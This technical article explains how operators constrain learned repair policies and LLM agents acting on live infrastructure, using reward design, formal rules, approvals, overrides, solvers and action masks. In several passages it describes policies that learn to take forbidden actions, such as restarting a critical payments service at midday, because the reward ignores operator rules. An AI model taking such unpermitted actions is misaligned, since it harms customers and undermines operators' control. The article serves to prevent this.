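# Safety constraints on autonomous actions in production systems

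## What a learned policy does in a production system

Safety constraints on autonomous actions limit what software may do to a production system without human approval. A production system is the live set of servers, databases and programs that handles real customers' requests, not the copies engineers use for testing. Software already does much of the routine upkeep, such as restarting a crashed program or adding capacity when traffic rises. In newer designs, these actions are chosen by a policy, a learned rule that maps the observed state of the system to an action. Operational rules are the operator's limits on which actions may run, when, on what and how often. A policy can become good at repairing a system and still choose a repair that the operator would not have permitted at that hour or on that service.

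Operators want the automation because outages are expensive. *E2E-REME* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry estimate that large enterprises lose on average more than $1,000,000 in direct costs per hour of downtime.

### The actions that operators automate

Large web applications usually consist of microservices, small programs that each do one job (such as login, search or payment) and call one another over a network. Each service tends to run as several identical copies, called replicas. A system such as Kubernetes starts and stops the replicas and assigns them to machines.

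Most automated repairs come from a short list. A restart stops a program and starts it again, which clears a hang but discards whatever the program held in memory. A rollback replaces the newest version with the previous one. Scaling adds or removes replicas. Migration moves a running workload to another machine. Quarantine cuts a suspect component off from the rest of the system. *AutoGuard* (2025), a proposed security layer for software delivery, does this by applying a restrictive network policy, scaling down the replicas and marking the program's image as quarantined.

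Any of these can do damage. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) mentions a restart that corrupts half-finished work in a service that stores data, and a rollback of a healthy replica that cuts capacity just as demand spikes.

Microsoft's cloud, Azure, used to apply one fixed procedure to every machine that looked likely to fail. *Advancing failure prediction and mitigation* (He) lists the steps: block new virtual machines from landing there, migrate the existing ones where possible, wait several days for short-lived ones to end, move the rest with an interruption, then send the machine for diagnosis. This was too slow when a disk was failing and too disruptive when the prediction was wrong. Microsoft replaced it with Narya, a service that tries different sequences of steps and measures how many interruptions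 follow. In one incident, Narya stopped new virtual machines from being placed on a suspect machine and moved nine existing ones off it safely. The machine failed the next evening, and the 15 still on it rebooted. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) reports that, by Microsoft's own measurement, Narya caused an average of 26% fewer interruptions than the old strategy.

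Azure is unusual in using a learned policy in production. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) describes production control as mostly hand-tuned. Google's Borg packs tasks onto machines under engineered rules, and the default scalers in Kubernetes compare one utilisation figure with a threshold. According to the paper, after a decade of research, reinforcement learning for orchestration (how many replicas to run, where to put them, how to route requests) is not in production use at scale. Narya's successor, described in *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* (Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues), has run since 2024 and uses learned choice. The two accounts are compatible because this system deals with failing machines rather than everyday scaling, and its learner is a contextual bandit, a simple kind of reinforcement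 learning that scores one decision at a time and plans no sequence.

### An invented online shop

A hypothetical online shop runs 40 services. Its operator has marked four of them as critical, so nobody may interrupt them without special approval. These are payments, login, the orders database, and the message queue that passes jobs between the other services. A learned repair policy monitors all 40 services. When an alarm fires, the policy selects one of five actions: restart, roll back, scale down, wait, or escalate the decision to the engineer on call. The operator has set three rules.

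1. No restart or scale-down of a customer-facing service on weekdays from 09:00 to 18:00.
2. No change to a critical service without approval.
3. At most two disruptive actions an hour. Restarts, rollbacks and scale-downs count as disruptive.

Restarting search at noon on a Tuesday breaks the first rule. Restarting payments at noon breaks the first and second rules, and restarting it at 3 a.m. still breaks the second. Restarting the program that compiles the accountants' reports is allowed at noon, unless two disruptive actions have already run since 11 a.m.

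The shop is made up, but it resembles what researchers build. Dai and colleagues worked with a 41-service test application and gave their policy 12 repair actions plus the options to escalate, wait or do nothing. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) presents a design for agents that repair data jobs, with a similar approval rule. Low-risk, reversible actions may go ahead automatically, while risky or business-sensitive ones need a person's review.

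### State, action, reward and policy

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by scoring the results of its actions. The usual model is the Markov decision process, which *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) defines by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now and r₁ is the reward one step later. A γ below 1 gives later rewards less weight.

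In the shop, the state consists of monitoring data: which service has raised an alarm, its error rate, the time of its last release, the time of day, and the number of disruptive actions in the past hour. The reward can follow the scheme of Dai and colleagues, who give +1 when an action resolves the incident, 0 for a partial fix or an escalation, and a negative score when the action fails or makes things worse.

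Suppose search hangs at 12:10 on a Tuesday. A restart fixes this kind of hang 80% of the time, and a failed restart scores −1 and ends the episode. (These numbers are also invented.) The expected reward of a restart is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. Escalating scores 0. If the policy waits five minutes, the hang clears by itself 10% of the time, and otherwise the policy faces the same choice again. With γ = 0.9, waiting once and then restarting is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 0.59, so restarting immediately is slightly better.

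The policy learns those percentages in training. Its choices are more or less arbitrary at first, and the learning algorithm shifts it, case by case, towards actions that scored well. The cases can come from the live system, a simulator, or logs of past incidents. Deployment starts when the policy's choices take effect in production. Some policies stop learning at that point, but Narya's continues, and it gives observations less weight as they age because the fleet keeps changing.

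Large language model agents with access to infrastructure are learned policies too. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) formalises such an agent as a model that reads the history of the interaction and induces a policy over the available actions. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) surveys work on training these agents by reward. Zhang and colleagues trained one to make repairs, first on expert examples, then in simulated failures, and then on feedback from real failures, until it could write and run its own repair scripts. Such an agent has far more actions to choose from than the shop's five, but the problem is otherwise the same.

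### Rules that the reward leaves out

The restart at 12:10 breaks the shop's first rule, but the reward does not account for that. Although the state includes the time of day, curing a hang earns +1 at both noon and midnight, so training gives the policy no reason to treat the two times differently. Longer training only makes the policy more reliable at finding the restart.

Published reward functions have the same gap. *Self-Healing Software Systems* (2025) proposes a reward based on recovery time, which favors the fastest fix regardless of what else it disrupts. *Learning to Remember* (2026), on automatic scaling, proposes a more careful reward with four weighted terms for response time, processor efficiency, the share of successful requests and stability. None of these terms accounts for the time of day or how critical a service is to the business. Dai and colleagues include both in the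 state, but their reward scores only the outcome of the repair. Their ratings also show that actions with the same chance of success can carry very different risks. Restarting a database and clearing a cache may both have a 70% chance of working, but they rate the blast radius (how much of the system the action can affect if it goes wrong) at 0.70 for the restart and 0.10 for the cache, and the chance of undoing the action at 0.25 and 0.98, respectively.

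A penalty for breaking a rule doesn't prevent violations when the prohibited repair scores high enough to outweigh it. In the shop, a penalty of 0.05 on midday restarts changes nothing, because the restart still scores 0.55 and waiting scores slightly less. A penalty of 0.1 is enough to make the policy wait. But for a different fault that a restart cures 90% of the time, the restart scores 0.8 before the penalty and 0.7 after it, so the policy restarts search at midday again.

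Khilji and colleagues re-ran a well-known learned autoscaler in its simulator and found that its cost function gave too little weight to the number of reconfigurations. That weight was 0.01, compared with 0.90 for meeting the service target. The learned policy made roughly 1,500 reconfigurations per test window, against 56 for a simple threshold controller, but the difference barely affected the combined score. They argue that a service-level objective, the speed or availability that an operator has promised, is a condition the system must meet, and that treating it as one term in a weighted sum is a category error. The argument seems at least as strong for a rule like "no change to payments without approval", which the operator does not intend to trade off against other goals.

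Rules also go missing because operators often take safety constraints for granted and never specify them. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe this, and add that violations are likely to be very rare in a system's logs. The shop's engineers do not restart payments at noon, so a policy that learns from their records has hardly any examples of what happens when someone does. Even a known limit can be hard to score. Azure's engineers could not easily add spare capacity to Narya's cost, because customers do not feel it directly and it cannot be seen from any single machine. They instead set an external cap on the number of machines Narya could block in a cluster at once.

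The closest published parallel to the shop is a payment service incident in tests by Dai and colleagues. After a network fault cut the service off, a policy trained on logged incidents without a safety constraint chose to restart it, which risked corrupting transactions in progress and spreading the failure to six other services. The conventional runbook, a fixed list of which repair goes with which fault, specified the same restart. This suggests that the problem is choosing repairs by likely success alone, which people who write runbooks also do. But it was one staged fault on a three-machine test cluster, so it can't show how often such choices occur.

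### Impossible actions and forbidden actions

Some actions fail because the system cannot carry them out. Khilji and colleagues describe an orchestration action as a call to a control plane, the interface through which software manages the machines, and each call has preconditions. For example, a controller cannot remove a replica when none exist. *REACH* (2025), which trains a policy to move services between machines, gives the example of moving a service to a machine without enough resources left. In production, Azure engineers tried a soft reboot, which reloads a machine's operating system while preserving its virtual machines, on 51 machines with suspected disk trouble. It succeeded on none of them because the machines did not pass the preliminary checks.

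A forbidden action passes all such checks. If the shop's policy sends a command to restart the payments service at noon, and its account has permission to restart services, Kubernetes restarts it. The rule against this exists only in a document or in the engineers' habits until someone puts it in a form that software can check.

A learned policy soon drops an impossible action, because it typically produces an error and no benefit. A designer can also read the preconditions off the interface before collecting any data. A forbidden action, however, may well resolve the incident and earn a reward of +1. Which actions are forbidden can also change from one day to the next, even when the machines stay the same. If the operator extends the protected hours to 22:00 for the Christmas season, evening restarts will still work, and a policy trained in October will keep choosing them.

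### The price of learning on the live system

A policy that learns by trial and error will make mistakes. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that exploratory actions on a real system "do not come for free," because the policy has to behave acceptably while it is still learning. *PBScaler* (2023) notes that trying out scaling plans on a running application would inevitably make it oscillate, so it trains a predictor on past measurements instead. *K8S Power Irrigation* (2026), which aims to save electricity, tests its policy in a simulator that replays measured outcomes, so that experimental settings don't disturb the physical machine.

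Both substitutes, simulators and logs, have weaknesses. According to Khilji and colleagues, public orchestration simulators omit much of the contention between workloads that dominates real performance. Simulators also don't include business hours unless someone programs them in. Logs cover only the actions people were willing to take. Dai and colleagues trained entirely from logged decisions because an untested action might cause an outage, but their logs came from an artificial operator that acted at random a quarter of the time, on isolated copies of the test system. Few real organizations would have records as varied.

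Levy and colleagues take the opposite view for Azure. They consider experiments on production workloads indispensable because nobody could predict offline which action would work best. Narya chose only among sequences that engineers had defined beforehand, because free exploration could have hurt customers. Judging a single action took 10 to 30 days of observation, and the controlled comparisons that produced a conclusive result took a median of 29.5 days and in one case 140.

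Azure could also spread its trials over so many machines that a poor choice interrupted only a small fraction of its customers. The shop has one payments service, so a failed trial there stops every sale until someone repairs the service.

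## Writing operational rules that a machine can check

Software can enforce a rule only if it can calculate whether any proposed action breaks it. The calculation uses the state of the system, the proposed action and the time. "Don't restart important things when people are busy" fails this test because a program cannot look up "important" or "busy". The operator has to replace each such word with something a program can read, such as a service label or a time of day.

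*Planning or Learning* (2026) compares ways of scheduling maintenance for several machine bearings. It includes a rule that forbids the policy from doing nothing when a bearing is nearly worn out, which the rule defines as having less than 25% of its life remaining. Formally, "do nothing" is forbidden if, for some bearing i, rᵢ/Rᵢ < 0.25 and fᵢ = 0, where rᵢ/Rᵢ is the fraction of the bearing's life that remains, and fᵢ is 0 until the bearing fails and 1 afterwards. The policy still chooses which bearing to maintain.

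### The shop's three rules as formulas

Every action in the invented shop has a type and a target service. Let D be the disruptive types (restart, rollback and scale-down), and let n(t) be the number of disruptive actions that started in the 60 minutes before t. Each condition below is true when the action breaks the rule.

- F₁: type ∈ {restart, scale-down}, and the target is customer-facing, and t falls on Monday to Friday, and 09:00 ≤ clock(t) < 18:00
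- F₂: type ∈ D, and the target is critical, and no valid approval exists for this action
- F₃: type ∈ D, and n(t) ≥ 2

The action may run only if all three conditions are false. All three are false for waiting and escalating in every state, so a permitted action is always available.

| | Restart payments, Saturday 03:10, one disruptive action in the past hour | Roll back search, Tuesday 14:30, one disruptive action in the past hour |
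|---|---|---|
| F₁ | False: weekend | False: the rule covers only restarts and scale-downs |
| F₂ | True: critical, no approval | False: search is not critical |
| F₃ | False: n = 1 | False: n = 1 |
| Result | Refused | May run |

The second result may surprise the operator, because a rollback interrupts search about as much as a restart does. The original sentence never mentioned rollbacks. Perhaps the operator wanted them available at midday, since a bad release does damage until somebody removes it, or perhaps nobody thought of them. Writing the formula at least forces someone to decide whether the rule should cover rollbacks.

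A rule must also define its time boundaries exactly. F₁ stops applying at exactly 18:00. In a scheduling tool from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, the hour range 9-17 stays active through 17:59, so an operator who typed 9-18 would protect the shop through 18:59. "Two an hour" is also ambiguous, so F₃ uses a rolling count. If the count reset on the hour instead, the policy could restart services at 11:58, 11:59, 12:00 and 12:01 without breaking the rule.

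### Targets, pace, reach and preconditions

F₂ assumes that an action has one target, but many real commands have several. A command to restart everything with the label "web" may restart payments without naming it. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark for agents that keep systems running, handles this by calculating the full set of targets from the arguments of each command that changes something. A rule can then compare that set with the list of protected services. The benchmark also requires an agent to attach each guarded action, such as editing a service's configuration, to an incident it has already reported.

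A rate limit caps how many actions run in a period, while a cooldown sets a minimum gap between two of them. A cooldown forbids action a if t − last(type, target) < c, where last is the time of the previous action of that type on that target and c is the minimum gap. Cooldowns can interact with time windows. Thales has a chaos-testing tool, which breaks parts of a system on purpose to see whether the rest copes, and the tool's timer counts only office hours. With office hours of 09:00 to 18:00, a two-hour gap that starts at 17:00 would end at 10:00 the next morning. The operator may want this, but the instruction "wait two hours" doesn't make it clear.

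Blast-radius caps need an estimate of how far an action's effects travel. Dai and colleagues calculate one from the dependency graph, the map of which service calls which. Their model follows paths of increasing length from the target, gives each length a learned weight, and estimates the chance that each service will be disturbed. The average of these chances is the action's score. The training labels record whether each service's response time, errors or load deviated within 60 seconds of a past action. The policy may not run an action whose score exceeds a threshold, and separate thresholds apply to the chance that the action cannot be undone and to the model's uncertainty. In their payment incident, the restart failed on the second of these, with a score of 0.59 against a limit of 0.55.

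An average over services gives each one equal weight. In the shop, an action certain to disturb only one service would score 1/40, or 0.025, whether that service is payments or the accountants' reports. A blast-radius cap therefore can't replace a list of critical services.

Preconditions describe what must be true elsewhere before an action runs. Examples in *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025), on automated software releases, include never deploying while a service that the new version depends on is degraded, and never widening a trial release if its error rate exceeds the old version's by more than 2%. *Evidence-Governed Deployment Readiness for Networked Agents on Industrial OT Infrastructure* (2026) applies preconditions to repairs on factory networks. Its planner tests each proposed repair Δ against a model M of the site. Every requirement c that holds in M must still hold in M ⊕ Δ,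 the model after the repair, so the planner rejects any repair that would break another workload's requirement. When the site changes, the system rechecks the requirements that the change may affect.

An approval has to apply to a particular action under particular conditions. If an engineer approves a payments restart at 02:00 and the policy carries it out at 11:00, the approval shouldn't count. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) proposes a signed certificate for each approved action, and a component that makes the change only after checking whether the state has drifted since the approval. In its example, an agent's request to fix a slow network by opening a firewall to the public internet goes to human review. *CAGE-1* (2026) proposes a similar sequence for restarting a production component: classify the action, assess the blast radius, check the agent's role and the time window, route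 high-impact requests to an approver, and issue a receipt before execution. Both works illustrate these steps with scenarios, so they are more useful for deciding what to check than for judging how well the checks perform.

All the rules so far allow whatever they do not forbid. For a new policy, it is safer to forbid whatever the rules do not allow. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers both defaults in its Change Calendar. An open-by-default calendar blocks actions only during listed events, while a closed-by-default calendar allows actions only during listed events. An automated procedure can check the calendar before it acts. AWS's *Adding Change Calendar dependencies to Automation runbooks* describes a procedure that launches a new server only if the calendar returns "OPEN".

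Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, apply the closed default to tools by describing each level of autonomy in terms of the tools an agent may use to read, the tools it may use to make changes, and the checks it cannot bypass. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, audited 22 operations systems built on language models. They classed 14 as advisers and six as investigators with read-only access. The other two could make changes, each only within a restricted set of tools or transactions.

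### Two opposite meanings of business hours

F₁ keeps the policy away from customer-facing services during the working day. Netflix did the opposite with the platform described in *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019), which deliberately made services slow or unavailable for a small sample of viewers to check that they could all still watch videos. The platform ran experiments only on weekdays from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., because engineers were then likely to be at work and could respond quickly if something went wrong.

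Other operators want to block automation during the same hours. In *Ability to define business work hours/safe intervention hours*, an unresolved request to Red Hat, a customer asks for a setting that would stop automated maintenance during the customer's business day, to avoid disruption and financial loss. Gremlin, which sells chaos-testing software, lets customers block tests during chosen hours, such as Mondays from noon to 5 p.m. in its documentation's example. AWS recommends using its calendar to block changes when demand is high, such as during a marketing promotion, or when few administrators are available, such as on holidays.

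The two policies limit different factors in the same loss. A rough estimate of the harm from acting at time t is p × u(t) × m(t), where p is the chance that the action goes wrong, u(t) is the number of orders lost per minute if it does, and m(t) is the minutes until somebody repairs it. At night, u is lower but m is higher.

Suppose a restart of the shop's search service goes wrong 20% of the time. At noon, a failure loses 40 orders a minute and an engineer repairs it in 10 minutes, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 40 × 10 = 80 orders. At 3 a.m., a failure loses only two orders a minute but takes an hour to repair, so the expected loss is 24 orders and the shop is right to prefer the night. A shop that sells worldwide at a steady 15 orders a minute would expect to lose 30 orders at noon and 180 at 3 a.m., so it should follow Netflix. The first shop may do better still by waiting until its engineers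 start work. If they start at 7 a.m., when a failure would lose five orders a minute and take 10 minutes to repair, the expected loss is 10 orders.

Delay also causes harm. If the fault in search is already losing one order a minute, waiting from noon until 18:00 loses 360 orders, far more than the 80 at risk from an immediate restart. Netflix can easily accept a strict window for chaos experiments because postponing one until Monday does almost no harm. Repairs are often more urgent, so an operator who copies either rule for repairs also needs an exception for urgent faults.

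Besides limiting experiments by time, Netflix capped the traffic that all concurrent experiments could affect at 5% of the total in any of its three geographical regions. If the limit applied to each experiment separately, two experiments that each affected 3% would both pass, even though together they could exceed 5%. The platform also stopped an experiment early if it detected excessive harm to customers. Netflix's ordinary monitoring data was typically five minutes old, so a separate program counted successful and failed video starts and reported them every second. The engineers had to raise the error threshold substantially because one malfunctioning device that kept retrying could inflate the count.

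Finally, no experiment could run during a failover, when Netflix moves traffic from a troubled region to the other two. The 5% cap depends on the platform's assumptions about how many requests each region receives, and those may no longer hold then. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (Fossati, Di Penta et al., 2025) reviewed 50 practitioner sources and found that containing an experiment's impact, as these limits do, became a concept in chaos testing after Netflix published its four original principles.

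### Deciding which services are critical

F₂ depends entirely on a label somebody has to assign. The team that owns a service knows how it works, but may not know who else relies on it or what an interruption costs the business. Netflix's experiments showed that some services were more critical to the business than their owners had intended. It seems sensible for the owner to propose the label and for someone responsible for the whole system to confirm it.

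Netflix also calculated a criticality score for each dependency of a service, as the product of four numbers:

- 100 for a call with protective code around it, which can supply a default answer when the call fails, or 1 for a plain network call
- 0, 10, 100 or 1,000, according to the share of incoming requests that trigger the dependency
- one plus the number of configured retries
- the number of related calls or wrappers

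A protected dependency used by half of all requests, with one retry and one underlying call, scores 100 × 1,000 × 2 × 1 = 200,000. A dependency used by fewer than 0.1% of requests scores zero. This scoring works for Netflix's purpose of deciding what to test first. It would be a poor way to decide what to protect, because the program that pays the shop's staff runs only once a month and would score zero.

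Labels become outdated as services change. Zhao and colleagues argue that an operational agent needs a versioned model that connects business functions with services, machines, owners and performance targets. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their blast-radius estimate uses a fixed dependency graph, which may need recalculating in systems that change within minutes. Netflix's platform classed any experiment on a dependency as unsafe if it had not recently collected data on that dependency. The shop could similarly treat a service as critical when its label is more than, say, 90 days old.

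The services that the four labelled ones depend on also need protection. Suppose payments cannot complete a sale without the currency conversion service, which nobody has labelled. If the policy restarts that service at 3 a.m. without approval, all sales stop. To find every service that needs protection, the operator can list the labelled services, add every service that something on the list cannot work without, and repeat until the list stops growing.

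The words "cannot work without" keep that list manageable. If every dependency counted, most of the 40 services might be protected, leaving the policy few services to act on. Netflix's service for remembering where a viewer stopped a film is useful, but playback works without it. Netflix judged whether a dependency could safely fail partly by checking that a default response was configured, and partly by checking monitoring data for evidence that the default had worked.

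### Hard rules and violation budgets

A hard rule must hold for every action, whereas a violation budget limits the average or total amount of rule-breaking or harm over many decisions. The usual way to express a budget is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which adds a cost c to the decision problem and requires the expected sum of γᵗc(sₜ, aₜ) to stay below a limit κ. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) points out that this limit does not prohibit individual violations. If the shop's policy makes 10,000 decisions a year and the operator tolerates forbidden restarts in 0.1% of them, the policy can interrupt payments on ten busy afternoons and stay within budget.

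Budgets suit harm that nobody can identify in advance. Software can check whether it is noon before it restarts anything, but it can't know whether the restart will work, so Dai and colleagues put their budget on failed repairs. They call it a hard operational requirement, although their formula limits only the expected cost. On their test cluster, the rate of failed or harmful repairs was 0.112 with a budget of 0.10 and 0.078 with a budget of 0.05, exceeding the budget in both cases. Their policy also applies the risk thresholds to each action separately, so an extreme action can fail the check even when the average is within budget.

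Bloor and colleagues describe an intermediate form, a constraint that must hold with probability at least 1 − δ at each step, where δ is the tolerated chance of failure. Setting δ to zero gives a hard rule. A probabilistic limit could suit a condition like "search must not run out of memory", which depends partly on how many customers turn up.

A "soft constraint" is usually a warning. In *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines*, for example, if response time exceeds 150 milliseconds, the release still goes ahead, but with closer monitoring and a slower rollout. An operator who wants a release to stop at that point has to write a hard rule.

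When the rule applies also matters. Bloor and colleagues separate safety during training, while the policy is still exploring, from safety after deployment. They think chemical plants and similar processes typically need hard safety in both phases, whereas standard constrained methods mainly address average safety after training. In *Planning or Learning*, the ban on inaction applies at every step of both training and evaluation. The paper's alternative method multiplies the penalty for bearing failures during training and then returns to the normal costs, in the hope that the policy has learned caution. After training, this method does nothing to stop the policy from making a dangerous choice.

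### What the policy must observe

If a policy's state omits the information behind a limit, other code can still enforce the limit by blocking forbidden actions, but the policy can't plan around it. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) studies a building where the law allows the operator to turn off the air conditioning three times a day to reduce peak electricity use. The policy's state includes the number of switch-offs left. Without that number, the policy couldn't distinguish having one switch-off left from having none when electricity use was the same, so it couldn't learn to save one for the worst peak. The shop's policy needs n(t) for the same reason.

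Rules based on the time of day can protect the wrong hours if the operator overlooks time zones or daylight saving. HashiCorp's *Schedule-based autoscaling* describes an autoscaler that evaluates every schedule in UTC, the international reference time, and warns users to convert local hours and account for daylight saving. If the shop is in Berlin and its operator enters 09:00 to 18:00 without converting, the rule protects 11:00 to 20:00 local time in summer and leaves the first two hours of the working day unprotected. If the operator converts the hours to 07:00 to 16:00 UTC in summer and never updates them, protection ends an hour early in winter, at 17:00 local time. Amazon's monitoring service lets users name a time zone but, according to AWS's *Schedule*, defaults to UTC if they don't.

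A rule needs a calendar to recognize holidays, because a weekday test treats Christmas Day as a normal working day when it falls between Monday and Friday. The AWS calendar can import events from Google, Outlook and iCloud calendars. An online shop may also need protection on Saturdays in the Christmas season, when F₁ would let the policy restart search at noon.

Other state variables depend on the job. Dai and colleagues, for example, also include the workload of the engineers on call. *Using RL-based Agent to Detect and Remediate ETL Pipeline Failures* (Benzon, 2026) describes a policy for repairing data jobs. The policy's state has five parts: the type of failure, the risk level, the number of retries, how much the data's structure has changed, and data quality. The retry count supports a rate limit, and the risk level supports a rule that sends high-risk cases to people.

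### Conflicting rules and emergency overrides

Rules often come from different people. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) lists regulators, cloud providers and the providers' customers as sources of policies an agent must follow. Two reasonable rules can contradict each other. Suppose the shop's security team requires a restart within four hours of any urgent security fix. If a fix for search arrives at 10:00 on a Tuesday, the deadline is 14:00, but F₁ forbids a restart until 18:00.

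Conflicts are most likely between rules that forbid actions and rules that forbid inaction. The bearing rule forbids inaction, and so does one of Benzon's rules, which bars the policy from merely logging a critical fault. If the shop banned waiting during a critical fault and also banned every available repair, the policy could only escalate. If someone then banned escalation at night to let the engineers sleep, the policy would have no permitted action during a critical fault at night.

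The operator can avoid this by keeping one safe action outside all the rules and by ranking the rules in advance. Two overlapping prohibitions can both apply, but when a prohibition conflicts with a duty to act, the higher-ranked rule applies. A person should handle any conflict between rules that nobody has ranked. The shop is small enough that a program can test every combination of service, action, hour and label before the rules take effect and list those that leave the policy with no permitted action.

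Some urgent cases will still need an exception. Even the customer who asked Red Hat to keep automation out of business hours allowed one during major issues. An emergency override should specify the rule it suspends, the actions and services it covers, the person who authorised it, and its start and end times. F₁ then blocks an action only if no override for that action is active at time t.

If search hangs at 12:10, the engineer in charge might suspend F₁ for restarts of search until 12:40. F₂ still protects payments, and F₃ still counts the restart. At 12:40, F₁ applies again without anyone having to restore it. The policy must not be able to create an override itself, or F₁ would no longer limit it.

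An override needs an explicit end time. In Microsoft's *sfctl chaos schedule*, a command for scheduling deliberate faults, the expiry date defaults to the last day of the year 9999. If an override had a similar default, omitting the end time would amount to deleting the rule.

### Rules written for a solver

Checking the shop's formulas takes only a few comparisons. Checking is harder when the policy chooses a general instruction that software could carry out in thousands of ways, some of which break a rule. *Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee, 2021) uses a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver here. The solver takes a set of logical and arithmetic conditions and searches for values that satisfy all of them, or proves that none exist.

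Their simulated network contains devices under attack and detectors that watch the connections between them. The detectors use energy, so they cannot all run at once. The policy chooses actions such as "slightly increase the share of active detectors" without specifying which ones. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if detector j on device i is on, and eᵢⱼ its expected energy use. The two requirements can then be written as:

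- Σᵢⱼ eᵢⱼxᵢⱼ ≤ E (total expected energy stays within the limit)
- Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≥ l for every device i (each device has at least l active detectors)

The solver looks for a selection of detectors that carries out the policy's instruction and satisfies both conditions. If there is none, the system does not execute the action. The policy receives a penalty and proposes another action for the same moment. The conditions can also include business requirements and expert instructions, such as an administrator's order to keep at least 20% of resources free. Because the solver is separate from the learning algorithm, an operator can change a requirement without rewriting the algorithm.

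After execution, a second check compares actual energy use, and the loss from wiping and reinstalling devices that turned out to be healthy, with their limits. The system can't know for certain whether a device is infected until it has reinstalled it, so the limit on that loss can't be a hard rule. By the time the solver finds a violation, the damage has happened, and the penalty can only influence later choices.

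Dutta and colleagues tested the agent on simulated networks of 100 and 200 devices against three kinds of attacker. Attackers reached their goal, control of half the devices, in far fewer than 1% of cases. The agent usually removed them within 100 time steps, though the simplest attacker lasted up to 175 on the larger network. Checking actions in advance raised the average reward in every comparison, by 17% to 70% on the larger network. These figures measure defence and cost, but they do not include a count of broken requirements with and without the solver, which would test the rules most directly.

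The agent can also add its own rules. If cutting a particular connection causes an intolerable business loss in several similar events, the agent concludes that the connection should stay up. It needs several events because one bad outcome may be chance. The shop would lose several afternoons of sales before the agent learned this rule for the payments service, so the operator should write that rule by hand.

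## Removing forbidden actions before the policy chooses

An action mask is a list that marks every action as allowed or forbidden in the current state. A program applies the mask before the policy chooses, so the policy can pick only from the allowed actions. When search raises an alarm, the program evaluates the shop's formulas F₁, F₂ and F₃ for each action on search, then marks the action 0 if it breaks a rule and 1 if it doesn't.

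A mask needs a fixed set of actions, such as the five available to the shop's policy. A language model agent that writes its own commands has no such set, so its operator needs a filter outside the policy that checks each finished command, whichever program wrote it.

### From scores to a choice

Many learned policies are neural networks that output one score per action. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If action a has score zₐ, its probability is exp(zₐ) divided by the sum of exp(z) over all actions.

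Suppose search hangs at 12:10 on a Tuesday. The network scores a restart at 2.0, a rollback at 1.0, waiting at 0.5 and escalating at 0. (F₁ also forbids scaling down at that hour, but this example omits it to keep the arithmetic short.) The program replaces the forbidden restart's score with a very large negative number, then applies softmax as usual.

| | Restart | Roll back | Wait | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
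| Score | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Probability without a mask | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Mask | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score after masking | −1,000,000,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Probability with the mask | 0 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Removing the restart redistributes its 0.58 probability among the other three actions in proportion to their existing probabilities, so a rollback remains about 1.65 times as likely as waiting.

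The negative number has to be large. If the program subtracted only 10 from the restart's score, the policy would still restart search about once in 16,000 such decisions. At least one action must also be allowed. If the mask forbade everything, the same huge penalty would apply to every score and cancel out, and the program would pick a forbidden action. If the penalty were minus infinity, the program would divide zero by zero. The shop avoids both problems because its rules always allow waiting and escalating.

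Some policies don't use probabilities and instead take the action with the highest score, which estimates future reward. Training updates each action's score using the best score available in the next state, so the mask must apply both when choosing an action and when finding that best next score. If the second step ignores the mask, training will credit a state with the estimated reward of a restart that is forbidden there. *Agentic-Kube* (Hamzeh, 2026) applies the mask in both steps when training a scheduler for Kubernetes.

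An operator with several rules also has to combine their masks. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* defines two ways to do this. The first allows an action only if both masks allow it. The second ranks the masks and applies the lower one only when the higher one forbids nothing. Ranking works for advice, which is how the paper uses it, but it is dangerous for prohibitions. At noon on a Tuesday, F₁ forbids restarting payments, so a combination that ranks F₁ higher would not apply F₂, and the policy could roll payments back without approval.

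### What a policy learns under a mask

Masks were common in game-playing systems before anyone examined them closely. Wilson, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency*, mention StarCraft II and Dota 2 as examples. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, justified masking theoretically and showed in experiments that it matters more as the number of invalid actions grows. According to *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026), Huang and Ontañón proved that masking before softmax keeps the policy gradient unbiased, which means that the training updates still point, on average, towards higher reward for the policy that runs with the mask.

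After each decision, a simple policy gradient method adjusts every action's score using G, the total reward that followed. For an action with probability P, the score changes in proportion to G × (1 − P) if the policy chose that action and −G × P if it didn't. Suppose an unmasked policy gives restarting search at noon a probability of 0.58, chooses it, and earns a reward of 1. The restart's score rises by 0.42 units, and the other scores fall. Under the mask, the restart has probability 0 and is never chosen, so decisions at noon don't change its score.

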